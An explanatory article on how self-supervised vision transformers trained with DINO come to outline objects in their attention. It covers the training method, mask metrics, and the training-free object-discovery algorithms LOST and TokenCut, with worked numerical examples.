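# Emergent object segmentation in self-supervised vision transformer attention

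## How a vision transformer attends, and how DINO trains one without labels

Emergent object segmentation is a side effect of how some image-recognition networks learn. A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts a picture into small square tiles and relates every tile to every other. When it trains on photographs with no labels saying what or where the objects are, the weights it gives to these relations can come to roughly trace the objects' outlines. Caron, Touvron and colleagues at Facebook AI Research reported the effect in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), in networks trained with a method they named DINO. Other researchers soon used it for object discovery, which means locating objects in images without human annotation.

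It is less clear how to interpret the effect. A network whose attention concentrates on a dog may represent the dog as a single object, or it may respond to whatever stands out from the background, to patches of similar fur, or to the category "dog". In an ordinary photograph of one dog on a lawn, all of these produce nearly the same attention map.

### Patches and tokens

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) built the vision transformer (ViT) by feeding image patches, in place of words, to a network designed for text. Cutting an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. The usual 224 × 224 image with 16 × 16 patches gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these into a vector, called the patch's token, which has 384 numbers in the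 small model, ViT-S, and 768 in the base model, ViT-B. Every layer of the network updates this token.

The model adds one more token to the 196 patch tokens, for a total of 197. This class token, written [CLS], starts as the same learned vector for every image and doesn't correspond to any patch. It gathers information from the patches as it passes through the layers, and its final state serves as the summary of the image. With 8-pixel patches, the sequence has 785 tokens and the maps described below are twice as fine in each direction, but the model runs more slowly. Caron and colleagues measured 1,007 images per second for the small model with 16-pixel patches (ViT-S/16) and 180 with 8-pixel patches (ViT-S/8).

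The network also adds a learned position vector to each token. At the start of training, these vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. A convolutional network, the older standard for images, has this structure built into every layer. If a ViT's attention later forms connected blobs, they are a result of training rather than of the architecture alone.

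### Attention and attention maps

The network then alternates between layers that process each token separately and self-attention layers, which are the only part of the network that moves information between tokens. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) infer from this that if a ViT groups patches into objects at all, the grouping has to arise through attention.

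The mechanism comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Three learned matrices turn each token into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token, divides each result by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, and applies a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights summing to 1. The output is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole layer is

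$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ offsets the tendency of long vectors to have large dot products. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. Large dot products push the softmax towards giving all the weight to one token, and learning then nearly stops. In ViT-S, $d$ is 64, so the dot products are divided by 8. If three patches have dot products of 16, 8 and 0, the division reduces these to 2, 1 and 0, and the patches receive weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, the first patch would receive a weight of more than 0.999.

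Each layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. ViT-S has six heads per layer and ViT-B has twelve.

An attention map is one row of this calculation, laid out as an image. The class token's row in one head has 197 weights. Removing the weight that the class token gives itself leaves 196, which are arranged in a 14-by-14 grid and enlarged to the size of the photograph. The bright squares mark the patches whose keys best match the class token's query. Caron and colleagues showed a separate map for each head in the last layer and found that the maps follow the outlines of objects. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the heads into a single map, which can look quite different because different heads may attend to different things in the same scene. Both kinds of map show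 only the weights and leave out each patch's value vector, which also affects what the class token takes from that patch.

A second way to examine the network is to compare patches directly, without the class token. The similarity between two patches is the dot product or cosine of their feature vectors, and the 196-by-196 table of these values is the Gram matrix. Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, use the patches' keys from the last layer as feature vectors, and their object-finding method, LOST, uses only these similarities. Studies of "DINO's attention" and "DINO's features" may therefore measure different things in the same network.

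### One step of DINO training

Distillation usually means training a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network that has already been trained. DINO uses self-distillation, in which the teacher has the same architecture as the student and its weights are a running average of the student's past weights.

1. The program cuts two large crops from the photograph, each typically covering more than half of it and resized to 224 pixels, and several small crops of 96 pixels, each covering less than half. It also distorts them at random, by changing colours or blurring.
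2. The student processes every crop. The teacher processes only the two large ones.
3. In both networks a small add-on network, the projection head, takes the final class token and outputs $K$ scores, which a softmax turns into a probability distribution. The $K$ slots have no names, and nobody assigns them to categories.
4. The loss compares each teacher distribution $P_t$ with the student distributions $P_s$ for all the other crops, by cross-entropy, $-\sum_k P_t^{(k)} \log P_s^{(k)}$. This is small when the student puts its probability where the teacher does.
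5. Gradient descent changes the student only. The teacher's weights then move a little towards the student's, by the rule $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1 over the course of training.

With ten small crops, each photograph gives 2 × 11 = 22 comparisons. In most of them, the student sees a small crop of just 36 patches, which may show an ear, while the teacher sees a crop showing most of the animal. The student has to produce the teacher's output, and it can do this only if its summary captures something the crops have in common. Li and colleagues suggest that this leads the model to pick out objects, because crops of one photograph tend to contain the same object. This explanation is plausible, but it needs support from training experiments.

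The small crops help with classification, though the tests described here did not measure segmentation. When Caron and colleagues trained ViT-S/16 for 300 epochs with only the two large crops, a linear classifier on the frozen features reached 72.5% on ImageNet, a standard set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Adding ten small crops raised this to 76.1%. The running-average teacher matters even more. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the stored images most similar to it, scored 72.8% with the running average and 66.6% with a teacher copied from the previous epoch. With a teacher copied from the current student, it scored 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 categories.

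That 0.1% is the result of collapse. Two networks trained to agree can do so perfectly by giving the same output for every image, either with all probability on one slot or with it spread evenly over all $K$. DINO prevents the one-slot solution by centring, which subtracts a running mean of the teacher's scores before the softmax, so that a slot with high scores for every image loses its advantage. Centring alone pushes the outputs towards the even spread, so DINO counters it with sharpening. Both networks divide their scores by a temperature before the softmax, and the teacher's temperature (0.04, rising to 0.07) is lower than the student's (0.1), which concentrates the teacher's probability on fewer slots. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 give the first slot a probability of 0.67 in the student and 0.92 in the teacher at a temperature of 0.04.

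Caron and colleagues checked that centring and sharpening are both necessary by removing each in turn. In both cases, the divergence between the teacher and student outputs fell to zero. Without centring, the teacher's entropy, a measure of how spread out its distribution is, also fell to zero, meaning all the probability was on one slot. Without sharpening, the entropy rose to its maximum, meaning the probability was spread evenly across all slots.

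DINO computes this loss from the class token alone. *Patch-Wise Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2023) treats this as DINO's main limitation, because the method disregards the patch tokens, and matching whole-image summaries may leave it unclear which object the summary should describe when a photograph contains several. The training signal reaches the patches only indirectly, because the class token's attention uses their keys and values. This is also true in the last layer, but the loss doesn't use the patch tokens which that layer outputs.

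So no term in the loss refers to an object, an outline or a position. Some preference for objects could still enter through the training images. Caron and colleagues trained on ImageNet with its labels removed, but people chose those images because each shows a recognisable thing. Li and colleagues note that ImageNet's labels correspond to the dominant object in each image.

### The models that researchers compare with DINO

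Six other model families recur in this literature. The most useful way to sort them is by where the loss applies. An image-level loss, like DINO's, acts only on the summary of the whole image, while a patch-level loss acts on individual patches.

The supervised ViT is the original design of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in which a classifier on the class token learns to predict a human-assigned label. It is a natural control for DINO because both use an image-level loss, and the architecture and trained token can stay the same while the label replaces the teacher's output as the training target. Many comparisons use versions trained with the DeiT or DeiT3 recipes.

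*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduces CLIP, which learns from 400 million image-text pairs. One network turns each image into a single vector, and another does the same for each text. Training on batches of 32,768 pairs raises the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the mismatched ones. The loss is image-level, and the supervision comes from language. OpenCLIP is an open-source replication.

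In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) train the masked autoencoder (MAE) by hiding 75% of an image's patches, 147 out of 196, and giving the main network only the remaining 49. A small decoder then reconstructs the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches, with no image-level term.

*iBOT* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2021) keeps DINO's class-token loss and adds a patch-level loss with equal weight. For about half of the training images, it blanks out between 10% and 50% of the patches in the student's input. The teacher receives the complete image, and the student is trained to match the teacher's output for each blanked patch. Of the models covered here, iBOT is the most similar to DINO, so comparing the two is the best way to look for the effect of a patch-level loss using existing models.

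Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) scaled up that combination in *DINOv2*. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter network on 142 million curated images, then distilled smaller models from it. They also gave the two losses separate projection heads. Zhou and colleagues had found that a shared head worked better, but at the larger scale separate heads did.

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled up to 6.7 billion parameters and a main training set of 1.689 billion images selected from public Instagram posts. Its loss is the sum of the DINO term, the iBOT term and a lightly weighted term that spreads the features of a batch apart. The model also has extra blank input tokens, called registers. A late training phase, called Gram anchoring, keeps the model's Gram matrix close to that of an earlier checkpoint.

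| Model | Image-level loss | Patch-level loss | Human-supplied signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | predict the label | none | category labels |
| CLIP | match image to text | none | texts |
| DINO | match the teacher's class-token output | none | none |
| MAE | none | reconstruct hidden pixels | none |
| iBOT, DINOv2, DINOv3 | match the teacher's class-token output | match the teacher's output for hidden patches | none |

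The models compared in the table differ in more than their loss. The released DINO models have 21 or 85 million parameters and were trained only on ImageNet. DINOv3 differs from them in size, data and training length as well as in its loss, so any of these could explain a gap between two downloaded models. Baxevanakis and colleagues mistakenly list DINOv2's 142-million-image set as the training data for DINO too.

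### Scoring a mask and a box

Two measures account for most of the numbers reported in this field. One is the Jaccard index, also known as intersection over union or IoU, which is the overlap of two regions divided by their union. Suppose an object fills 40 patches, a network's mask covers 50, and 30 patches lie in both. The union is 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 patches, so the index is 30/60 = 0.5, even though the mask covers three quarters of the object.

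CorLoc ("correct localization") applies the same index to rectangular boxes. A method proposes one box per image, and the image counts as correct if that box has a Jaccard index above 0.5 with any of the annotators' object boxes. If the best overlaps in four images are 0.82, 0.61, 0.48 and 0.10, two of the four pass and CorLoc is 50%. The threshold is fairly loose, since a box of exactly the right size can be almost a third of its width off to one side and still pass. A photograph of six people also passes if the method finds one of them, so CorLoc measures whether a method finds an object without testing whether it can tell that object from its neighbours.

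### Saliency, segmentation and binding

Two brown horses stand in a field. The nearer one hides the middle of the other, so the farther horse is visible only as a head on the left and a rump on the right.

Saliency is how strongly a region stands out from the rest of the image, whatever it contains. A saliency map of this scene would show both horses as one bright area, and might include a red bucket beside them. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel by category. It leaves out the bucket or labels it separately, but the horses still form a single region marked "horse". Instance segmentation gives each individual its own mask, so the farther horse's head and rump share one mask and the nearer horse has another. Siméoni and colleagues, who designed LOST, say it cannot separate overlapping objects of the same class. In 2021 they knew of no method that could do so without supervision.

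Object binding means that a network internally represents which parts of a scene belong to the same individual object. Instance segmentation can succeed without it, because a detector trained on the network's features may learn to separate the two horses by itself. Good masks from such a detector would then be weak evidence that the network had bound each horse's parts together. To test binding more directly, Li and colleagues train a probe, a small classifier on the frozen network's activations, to predict whether two patches lie on the same object.

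Even this question can often be answered correctly from distance, appearance or category, because two patches of one object usually lie close together and look alike, and patches of different objects mostly belong to different categories. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) finds that the same-object signal in DINOv2 and DINOv3 fades as the patches move apart, and that it separates two objects of the same class less reliably than two of different classes. The farther horse is hard on both counts because its head and rump are far apart and the patches between them belong to another horse.

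## Direct inspection: masks read from the class token's attention

The first evidence for the effect was visual. Caron and colleagues took a ViT-S/8 trained with DINO and coloured in the patches that the class token attended to in each head of the last layer. They used larger photographs than the model had seen in training, which gave a grid of 60 by 60 patches and much finer maps than the usual 14 by 14. Different heads marked different things, including partly hidden bushes and a small flag. They concluded that the features "explicitly contain the scene layout and, in particular, object boundaries". Their appendix adds examples picked at random from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that DINO had not trained on, so the effect doesn't depend on a few hand-picked photographs.

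### Turning an attention map into a mask

To measure the effect, they converted the maps into masks. For one head, sort the patches by weight, $a_1 \ge a_2 \ge \dots \ge a_N$, with the weights rescaled to sum to 1. The mask consists of the first $m$ patches, where $m$ is the smallest number for which

$$a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_m \ge 0.6.$$

The mask keeps 60% of the attention mass, so its size depends on how the head's attention is distributed. The mask is small when attention is concentrated on a few patches and covers 60% of the image when attention is spread evenly.

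Suppose an image has ten patches and an object fills five of them. The weights on the object are 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.07, and each of the five background patches has a weight of 0.05. At a threshold of 60%, the mask consists of the three patches with the largest weights, which add up to 0.60. All three lie on the object, but the Jaccard index is 3/5, or 0.6, because the mask misses the object's other two patches. Raising the threshold to 80% on the same attention map adds those two patches and one background patch, and the index rises to 5/6, or 0.83. At 90%, the mask includes three background patches and the index falls to 5/8, or 0.63.

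Caron and colleagues compared their masks with hand-drawn ones for the validation images of PASCAL VOC12, a standard set of photographs with outlines for 20 object categories.

| Jaccard index (%) | ViT-S/16 | ViT-S/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained (random weights) | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| Supervised | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| DINO | 45.9 | 44.7 |

The untrained network scores well above zero because even a useless mask overlaps the object somewhere. A mask covering the whole photograph has a Jaccard index equal to the share of the photograph that the object fills, so 22% is roughly the expected score if objects fill about a fifth of the image. Supervised training adds 5 points over the untrained network with 16-pixel patches and 2 with 8-pixel patches, while DINO adds 24 and 23. DINO's larger gain can't come from labels, since it was trained without them. But DINO's masks are still rough, with an average Jaccard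 index below one half.

### How much depends on the head and the threshold

The last layer of ViT-S has six heads, so it gives six masks per image. Caron and colleagues say that their pictures show the best head for each model, but they don't explain how they chose the head behind each score. According to *Spatial Entropy as an Inductive Bias for Vision Transformers* (2022), they computed the Jaccard index of every head's mask against the true mask and kept the highest. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues ran a similar test in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), and their published script, *evaluate_segmentation.py*, applies this rule separately to each labelled region. In a photograph of a rider on a horse, the masks for the rider and the horse can therefore come from different heads.

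If Caron and colleagues did the same, which seems likely, their scores are an upper bound. They show that one of the six heads usually contains a passable mask, but finding that head requires annotations, which the method is supposed to do without. Anyone with unannotated photographs needs another way to choose a head, including users of DINO-seg, a simple object-discovery method that thresholds the same maps. Comparing the three networks in the table is safer because the best head is chosen the same way for each, although this choice helps a network more when its heads differ from one another.

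The main text of Caron and colleagues gives the threshold as 60% of the attention mass, but their appendix reports the same three ViT-S/16 scores with a threshold of 80%, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake. Naseer and colleagues kept 90% and got 29.2 for a supervised network of the same size, while *Spatial Entropy as an Inductive Bias for Vision Transformers* kept 60% and got 19.18. These networks were trained separately, so the threshold isn't the only difference, but a ten-point spread in the supervised baseline is a reason not to read much into small gaps between papers. DINO's 45.9 is well above all of these baselines.

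The Jaccard index on these images also seems to partly measure how compact the attention is. The *Spatial Entropy* study added a term to supervised training that penalises attention scattered over many separate regions, and removed a shortcut around the last attention layer. The score rose from 19.18 to 31.19, still well short of DINO's. The added term makes no reference to objects, but it rewards attention that forms a few large blobs, and objects in photographs tend to be blobs.

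Caron and colleagues caution that the maps are smooth and were not optimised to produce masks. On a smooth map the weights fall off gradually around an object, so there is no obvious cutoff for the mask's edge. The benchmark also covers only 20 categories, which don't include flags, so neatly outlining a flag doesn't improve a head's score.

The variety among heads makes it hard to summarise a network with a single map. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, sorted the heads of a DINO-family network by their patch similarities on 4,000 COCO images. Four of the twelve heads in the last layer fell mostly outside the group they identified as object-centred, while several heads in earlier layers fell inside it. If this grouping is right, averaging the last layer's heads would mix useful maps with noise. But the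 criterion is somewhat circular, because they took the group with the most last-layer heads to be the object-centred one. They also judged heads by similarities between patches, so a head outside the group could still have a clean class-token map.

In the table, DINO scores slightly lower with 8-pixel patches than with 16-pixel ones, even though smaller patches can follow an outline more closely. The coarseness of the grid is therefore not the main limit on these masks.

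### What the patches retain: the video test

Patch size matters much more in a second test by Caron and colleagues, which doesn't use attention maps. The test uses DAVIS-2017, a benchmark of short videos with a mask for each object. In the version they used, the method receives the true masks for the first frame and has to follow the objects through the rest (Ding, Qian and colleagues, 2023, *Betrayed by Attention*). Caron and colleagues did this without further training, by comparing the network's output patch features. Each patch in a new frame takes its label from the most similar patches in earlier frames. The score averages region overlap and contour accuracy.

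DINO scored 61.8 with ViT-S/16 and 69.9 with ViT-S/8. The larger ViT-B scored 62.3 and 71.4 with the same patch sizes, so halving the patch width helped far more than quadrupling the number of parameters. STC, a self-supervised method trained on video, scored 67.6 with a small convolutional network, and STM, a system trained with annotated masks, scored 81.8. DINO's results are good for a network trained only on still images, with a loss that doesn't use its output patch tokens. The patch tokens evidently keep enough detail about what each patch shows and where it lies to be recognised in later frames.

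However, this is a test of tracking. The method starts with the objects already labelled in the first frame, including which of two similar dogs is which, and uses the features only to carry those labels forward. Neighbouring frames look much alike, so matching colour and texture can account for much of the tracking.

The supervised ViT-S/8 scored 66.0, only 3.9 points behind DINO, although its attention masks were 21 points behind. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a supervised network retains much of the same spatial information in its patches, even though its class token doesn't concentrate on the object. Looking only at the class token's attention would therefore badly underestimate how much of that information the network has kept.

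### The same foreground from every patch

The maps so far all use the class token's query. Every patch also has a query, and so has its own attention map. If the network held a separate mask for each object, the map for a patch on a dog should highlight the dog, and the map for a patch on the ball beside it should highlight the ball.

In *Efficient Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning*, which introduced the EsViT model, Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) examined these maps for DINO, again keeping 60% of the mass. The last layer marked the foreground consistently across heads, whether the query patch lay in the foreground or the background. The paper suggests that this happens because a photograph's crops share its main object.

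When a background query, such as a patch of lawn, attends to the dog, its map looks like a ranking of patches by their importance to the whole image and doesn't mark the region the query belongs to. Every query shares this ranking, which measures saliency and so can't separate one dog from another.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, found much the same in a ViT-B/16 trained with MoCo v3, a contrastive method that pulls together the summaries of two crops of one photograph and pushes apart those of different photographs. In the later layers, queries from two different places in the image produced almost identical maps in all heads. In SimMIM, a network trained to reconstruct hidden patches, the maps varied with the query. DINO has no explicit term for pushing summaries apart, but Park and colleagues report that it behaves consistently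 with MoCo v3. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) presents a mathematical version of the contrast between the two kinds of training, in which contrastive learning collapses to global attention patterns and masked reconstruction learns diverse ones.

Park and colleagues measured the collapse with normalised mutual information. Pick a query patch $q$ at random, then pick a patch $k$ using the query's attention weights as probabilities. The measure is

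$$\frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}},$$

where $I$ is how much knowing $q$ reveals about $k$, and $H$ is entropy. If all queries share one map, the result is 0. If each patch attends to a single patch of its own, it is 1. The contrastive network scored well below SimMIM in the later layers.

A low value on this measure is weaker evidence for a shared map than it seems, because a network that separated objects perfectly could also score near the bottom of the scale. Suppose an image is divided equally between two objects, and each of the 196 patches attends evenly to the 98 patches of its own object. Knowing the query then reveals only which half of the image it attends to, so the measure is $\log 2 / \log 196 \approx 0.13$. The near-identical pictures are better evidence, but Park and colleagues took them from ImageNet, where most photographs have one dominant object, and two queries on the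 same dog should give the same map under either account. The background queries of Li, Yang and colleagues are therefore the clearest sign of a shared map.

In DINO's last layer, the sameness may also be a by-product of training. The loss uses only the class token's output from that layer, so training never optimizes the patches' own maps there. But the layer applies the same query matrix to patches as to the class token, and its keys have adapted to the class token's query, so the patches' maps may come to resemble the class token's. This wouldn't explain the collapse that Park and colleagues saw in earlier layers, whose patch outputs do feed into the loss.

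They also looked at what the shared map does to the tokens. When every patch takes the same weighted average, the layer adds nearly the same vector to all 196 of them. Adding the same vector to two tokens doesn't change the distance between them, so the existing differences between patches stay largely intact. But the averages of different images move apart, which makes the images easier to distinguish and so suits an image-level loss.

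This helps explain how DINO can do well on video despite a shared attention map. In another example, Li, Yang and colleagues mirrored and recoloured ImageNet photographs, then matched each patch to the one with the most similar features in the altered copy. With DINO's features, 95% of the matches were correct. They suspect that detail from the early layers reaches the final layer through skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. So the patches can remain distinct even when the late attention is nearly the same for all of them.

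Some evidence, however, suggests that the attention maps differ between reference points. Caron and colleagues show last-layer maps from several points in the same COCO photograph, and say that these separate the objects. Ding and colleagues grouped the patches of video frames by the similarity of their last-layer attention maps, averaged over heads, which would be impossible if all the maps were identical. This gave better masks than grouping the patches by the similarity of their output features, with a Jaccard index of 60.3 against 47.4 on DAVIS-16, which has one foreground mask per video, and 26.7 against 14.7 on the multi-object DAVIS-17.

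The maps must therefore differ somewhat. A grouping algorithm can use small differences in the weights that disappear when one keeps only the top 60% and looks at the result. Patch size may also matter, because both of these studies show pictures from networks with 8-pixel patches, while Park and colleagues used 16-pixel patches. But maps that differ don't necessarily provide a separate mask for each object. Ding and colleagues describe their groups as distinguishing objects of different categories, which doesn't cover the harder case of two objects of the same category, such as two horses. The low score on DAVIS-17 also suggests that this method separates multiple objects poorly without further training. Late attention seems to be mostly a shared foreground map, with a weaker signal about which part of the foreground a patch belongs to.

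### What the weights leave out

A map of attention weights, even a perfect one, doesn't fully describe what the network does, because it leaves out the value vectors. A patch with a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.05. A patch with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.2, which is four times as long, but the patch looks five times dimmer on the map.

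The location of the attended information is also less certain than it looks. By the twelfth layer, each patch token has mixed with the others eleven times. A bright square over a dog's ear marks the token that began as the ear, but that token may now carry information from the rest of the dog or from the lawn. The *Spatial Entropy* study also cites earlier work showing that patch tokens in the last layers of a ViT pass mostly through the skip connections, so a patch's own attention map there may describe only a small change to that patch.

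Attention between two patches also does not mean that they belong together. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* analysed the product of the query and key matrices and found that early layers attend more to similar tokens, while late layers attend increasingly to dissimilar ones. The paper interprets the early pattern as grouping and the late one as gathering context. A lawn patch that attends to a dog is a plausible example of gathering context. The class token may attend to areas beyond the object for similar reasons. Rawlekar and colleagues argue that its maps contain stray bright spots because it has to summarise the whole image, including texture and context such as the water around a boat, which helps in recognising the boat.

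Attention maps have a reasonable defense, because in the last layer the class token can take information from the patches only through these weights. A patch whose weight is close to zero in every head therefore has almost no direct influence on the class token in that layer, unless its value vector is enormous. The weights also overlap with hand-drawn masks regardless of what the value vectors contain. Object discovery requires only the object's location, so it doesn't matter here how the network uses that information.

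Testing the claim that the network relies on objects requires changing something and measuring the effect. Naseer and colleagues came close to such a test. They used DINO's class-token attention to choose the most salient patches of an image, blacked them out, and measured how well other networks could still classify it. Vision transformers were much more robust to this than convolutional networks. The experiment shows that DINO's maps are useful for finding the foreground, but it can't show whether DINO's own output depends on the patches it attends to, because it tested other networks.

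An attention map can thus show that a network trained without labels has information about where the foreground is, in a form simple enough to read directly. It can't show whether anything in the network connects the farther brown horse's head to its rump, because a map in which every patch of both horses is bright would look the same either way.

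## Training-free algorithms: finding an object from patch similarities

A class-token map gives each patch a weight in the summary of the whole image, but it doesn't relate patches to one another. Researchers who wanted to find objects without annotation therefore soon turned to patch similarities. Their algorithms use a frozen network, usually DINO, to compare the patches within a single photograph, then draw one box around the predicted object. Nothing is trained, so a good box must come from some mix of what the network has already learned and what the designers assumed about photographs.

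### Why researchers left the class token

Siméoni and colleagues compared LOST, their method, with a baseline called DINO-seg, which uses the class token's attention. DINO-seg takes one head of the last layer of ViT-S/16, keeps the 60% of patches with the largest attention weights, and draws a box around the largest connected region among them. Caron and colleagues had instead kept the patches that hold 60% of the attention mass, which can be only a handful. If the description of DINO-seg is literal, its mask starts out covering 60% of the image even when the attention is concentrated on a small bird, so it is a rather weak baseline.

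The choice of head also matters a lot. On VOC07, the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, the six heads had CorLoc scores between 21.6% and 45.8%. The published figure is for the best head, which was chosen with the help of annotations. Siméoni and colleagues also tried selecting a box for each image without annotations, by taking the one that overlaps most, on average, with the boxes from the other five heads. This scored 46.1%, barely better than the best single head, so the main problem was the poor quality of even the best boxes rather than the choice of head.

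In *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery Using Normalized Cut*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) argue that the attention maps of different patches highlight different regions of an object, so a method that uses all the patches has more information than one that uses a single query. Their algorithm, TokenCut, compares every pair of patches.

Working within a single image also saves computation. Many earlier discovery methods searched a collection of images for recurring regions, and the number of comparisons grew with the square of the number of images. LOST and TokenCut process each image separately, so twice as many images take twice as long.

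### LOST: start from the patch with the fewest links

LOST describes each patch $p$ by a vector $f_p$ that joins its last-layer keys from all the heads, which gives 6 × 64 = 384 numbers in ViT-S. The algorithm assumes that patches of the same region, object or background, correlate more with each other than with patches of the other region, and that an object covers less of the image than the background does. It has five steps.

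1. Link every pair of patches for which $f_p \cdot f_q \ge 0$, and count each patch's links $d_p$, including its link to itself.
2. Take the patch with the fewest links, $p^*$, as the seed. If the assumptions hold, a background patch has many others like it and an object patch has few.
3. Expand the seed. Among the $k$ patches with the fewest links, where $k$ is usually 100, keep those with a link to $p^*$. Call this set $S$.
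4. Build a mask from every patch $q$ for which $\sum_{s \in S} f_q \cdot f_s \ge 0$, meaning that $q$ correlates positively with the seeds on average.
5. Keep the connected part of the mask that contains $p^*$, and draw the tightest box around it.

For example, an image might consist of six patches in a row, four of lawn followed by two of a dog. If two patches of the same kind have a dot product of 1, and a lawn patch and a dog patch have a dot product of −0.5, each lawn patch has 4 links and each dog patch has 2, so the seed is a dog patch. With only six patches, all of them are candidates for the expansion, and $S$ consists of the two dog patches. In the fourth step, a dog patch has a sum of 1 + 1 = 2 and enters the mask, while a lawn patch has a sum of −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 and is excluded. The two dog patches touch, so the box encloses exactly the dog.

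On real photographs, much of LOST's accuracy comes from the expansion step. Siméoni and colleagues measured a CorLoc of 38.3% on VOC07 with the seed alone ($k = 1$), rising to 58.8% with $k = 50$ and 61.9% with $k = 100$, then levelling off. The boxes from a single seed were small and tended to cover what was probably the object's most distinctive part. A patch on a dog's face is therefore not reliably similar to every other patch of the dog, so LOST has to combine several overlapping sets of similar patches to cover the whole object.

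### TokenCut: divide all the patches into two groups

LOST depends heavily on where its first seed falls. TokenCut instead looks for the best division of the whole image into two groups. It also uses the last layer's keys, but compares them by cosine similarity, which ignores their lengths. It gives each pair of patches a link weight $W_{ij}$ of 1 if their similarity is at least 0.2, and 0.00001 otherwise. The tiny weight keeps every patch connected to every other.

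A good division should cut few strong links. Minimising the total weight of the cut links would often chop off a tiny group, however, because a tiny group has few links to cut. The normalized cut, which Shi and Malik introduced for image segmentation in 2000, corrects for this by dividing by each group's total link weight. For two groups $A$ and $B$, it minimises

$$\frac{C(A,B)}{C(A,V)} + \frac{C(A,B)}{C(B,V)},$$

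where $C(A,B)$ is the total weight of the links between the groups and $C(A,V)$ is the total weight of the links from $A$ to all patches, including its own.

In the six-patch image, eight pairs of patches join the dog to the lawn, each with a weight of 0.00001, so separating the dog from the lawn cuts a total weight of 0.00008. The lawn's total link weight is about 4 × 4 = 16 and the dog's is about 2 × 2 = 4. The normalized cut is 0.00008/16 + 0.00008/4 = 0.000025. Splitting off a single lawn patch would cut three strong links, for a normalized cut of about 3/4 + 3/16 = 0.94.

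With six patches one could try every division, but a 480 × 480 photograph has 900 patches and about $2^{899}$ divisions. The standard shortcut is to give each patch a number $y_i$ instead of a group, and to minimise

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}(y_i - y_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i y_i^2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i d_i y_i = 0,$$

where $d_i$ is now the total link weight of patch $i$. The numerator penalises different numbers for patches with a strong link. The condition rules out the useless solution in which every patch has the same number. With the $d_i$ on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, the solutions satisfy

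$$(D - W)\,y = \lambda D y.$$

The smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ is 0 and belongs to the useless solution. TokenCut takes the eigenvector of the second smallest.

For the six patches, this eigenvector is about 1 on each lawn patch and −4 on each dog patch. The values are uneven because of the condition, since the lawn contributes 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 to the sum and the dog contributes 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16. For a lawn patch, the left side of the equation comes only from its two weak links to the dog and equals 2 × 0.00001 × (1 + 4) = 0.0001. The right side is $\lambda$ × 4 × 1, so $\lambda$ is 0.000025, the same as the normalized cut of this division.

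TokenCut then splits the patches at the mean of the eigenvector, here (4 − 8)/6 ≈ −0.67, which separates the dog from the lawn. The signs don't indicate which side is the object, because reversing all of them gives an equally valid eigenvector. Wang and colleagues assume that the foreground has weaker links to the image as a whole, so its patches should have the larger absolute values. TokenCut therefore selects the side containing the largest absolute value, here 4, which is the dog. As in LOST, the box encloses only the connected region containing that patch.

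*Deep Spectral Methods* (Melas-Kyriazi, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2022) uses a closely related calculation. Its link weights keep the strength of each positive key similarity and add a term for similar colours in nearby pixels, which restores detail finer than a patch. The method divides the image by the sign of the eigenvector and takes the smaller region as the object, which is again the dog in the six-patch image.

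They also use the next few eigenvectors, which divide the image further. In one photograph, this separates a dog from a cat. The animals belong to different categories, though, so the example doesn't show that the features would separate two dogs.

### When the object fills most of the picture

If the dog instead fills four of the six patches and the lawn two, each dog patch has 4 links and each lawn patch has 2. LOST takes a lawn patch as its seed and draws its box around the lawn. In TokenCut's eigenvector, the dog patches have values near 1 and the lawn patches have values near −4, so TokenCut also chooses the lawn. Deep Spectral Methods chooses the lawn too, because it is now the smaller region.

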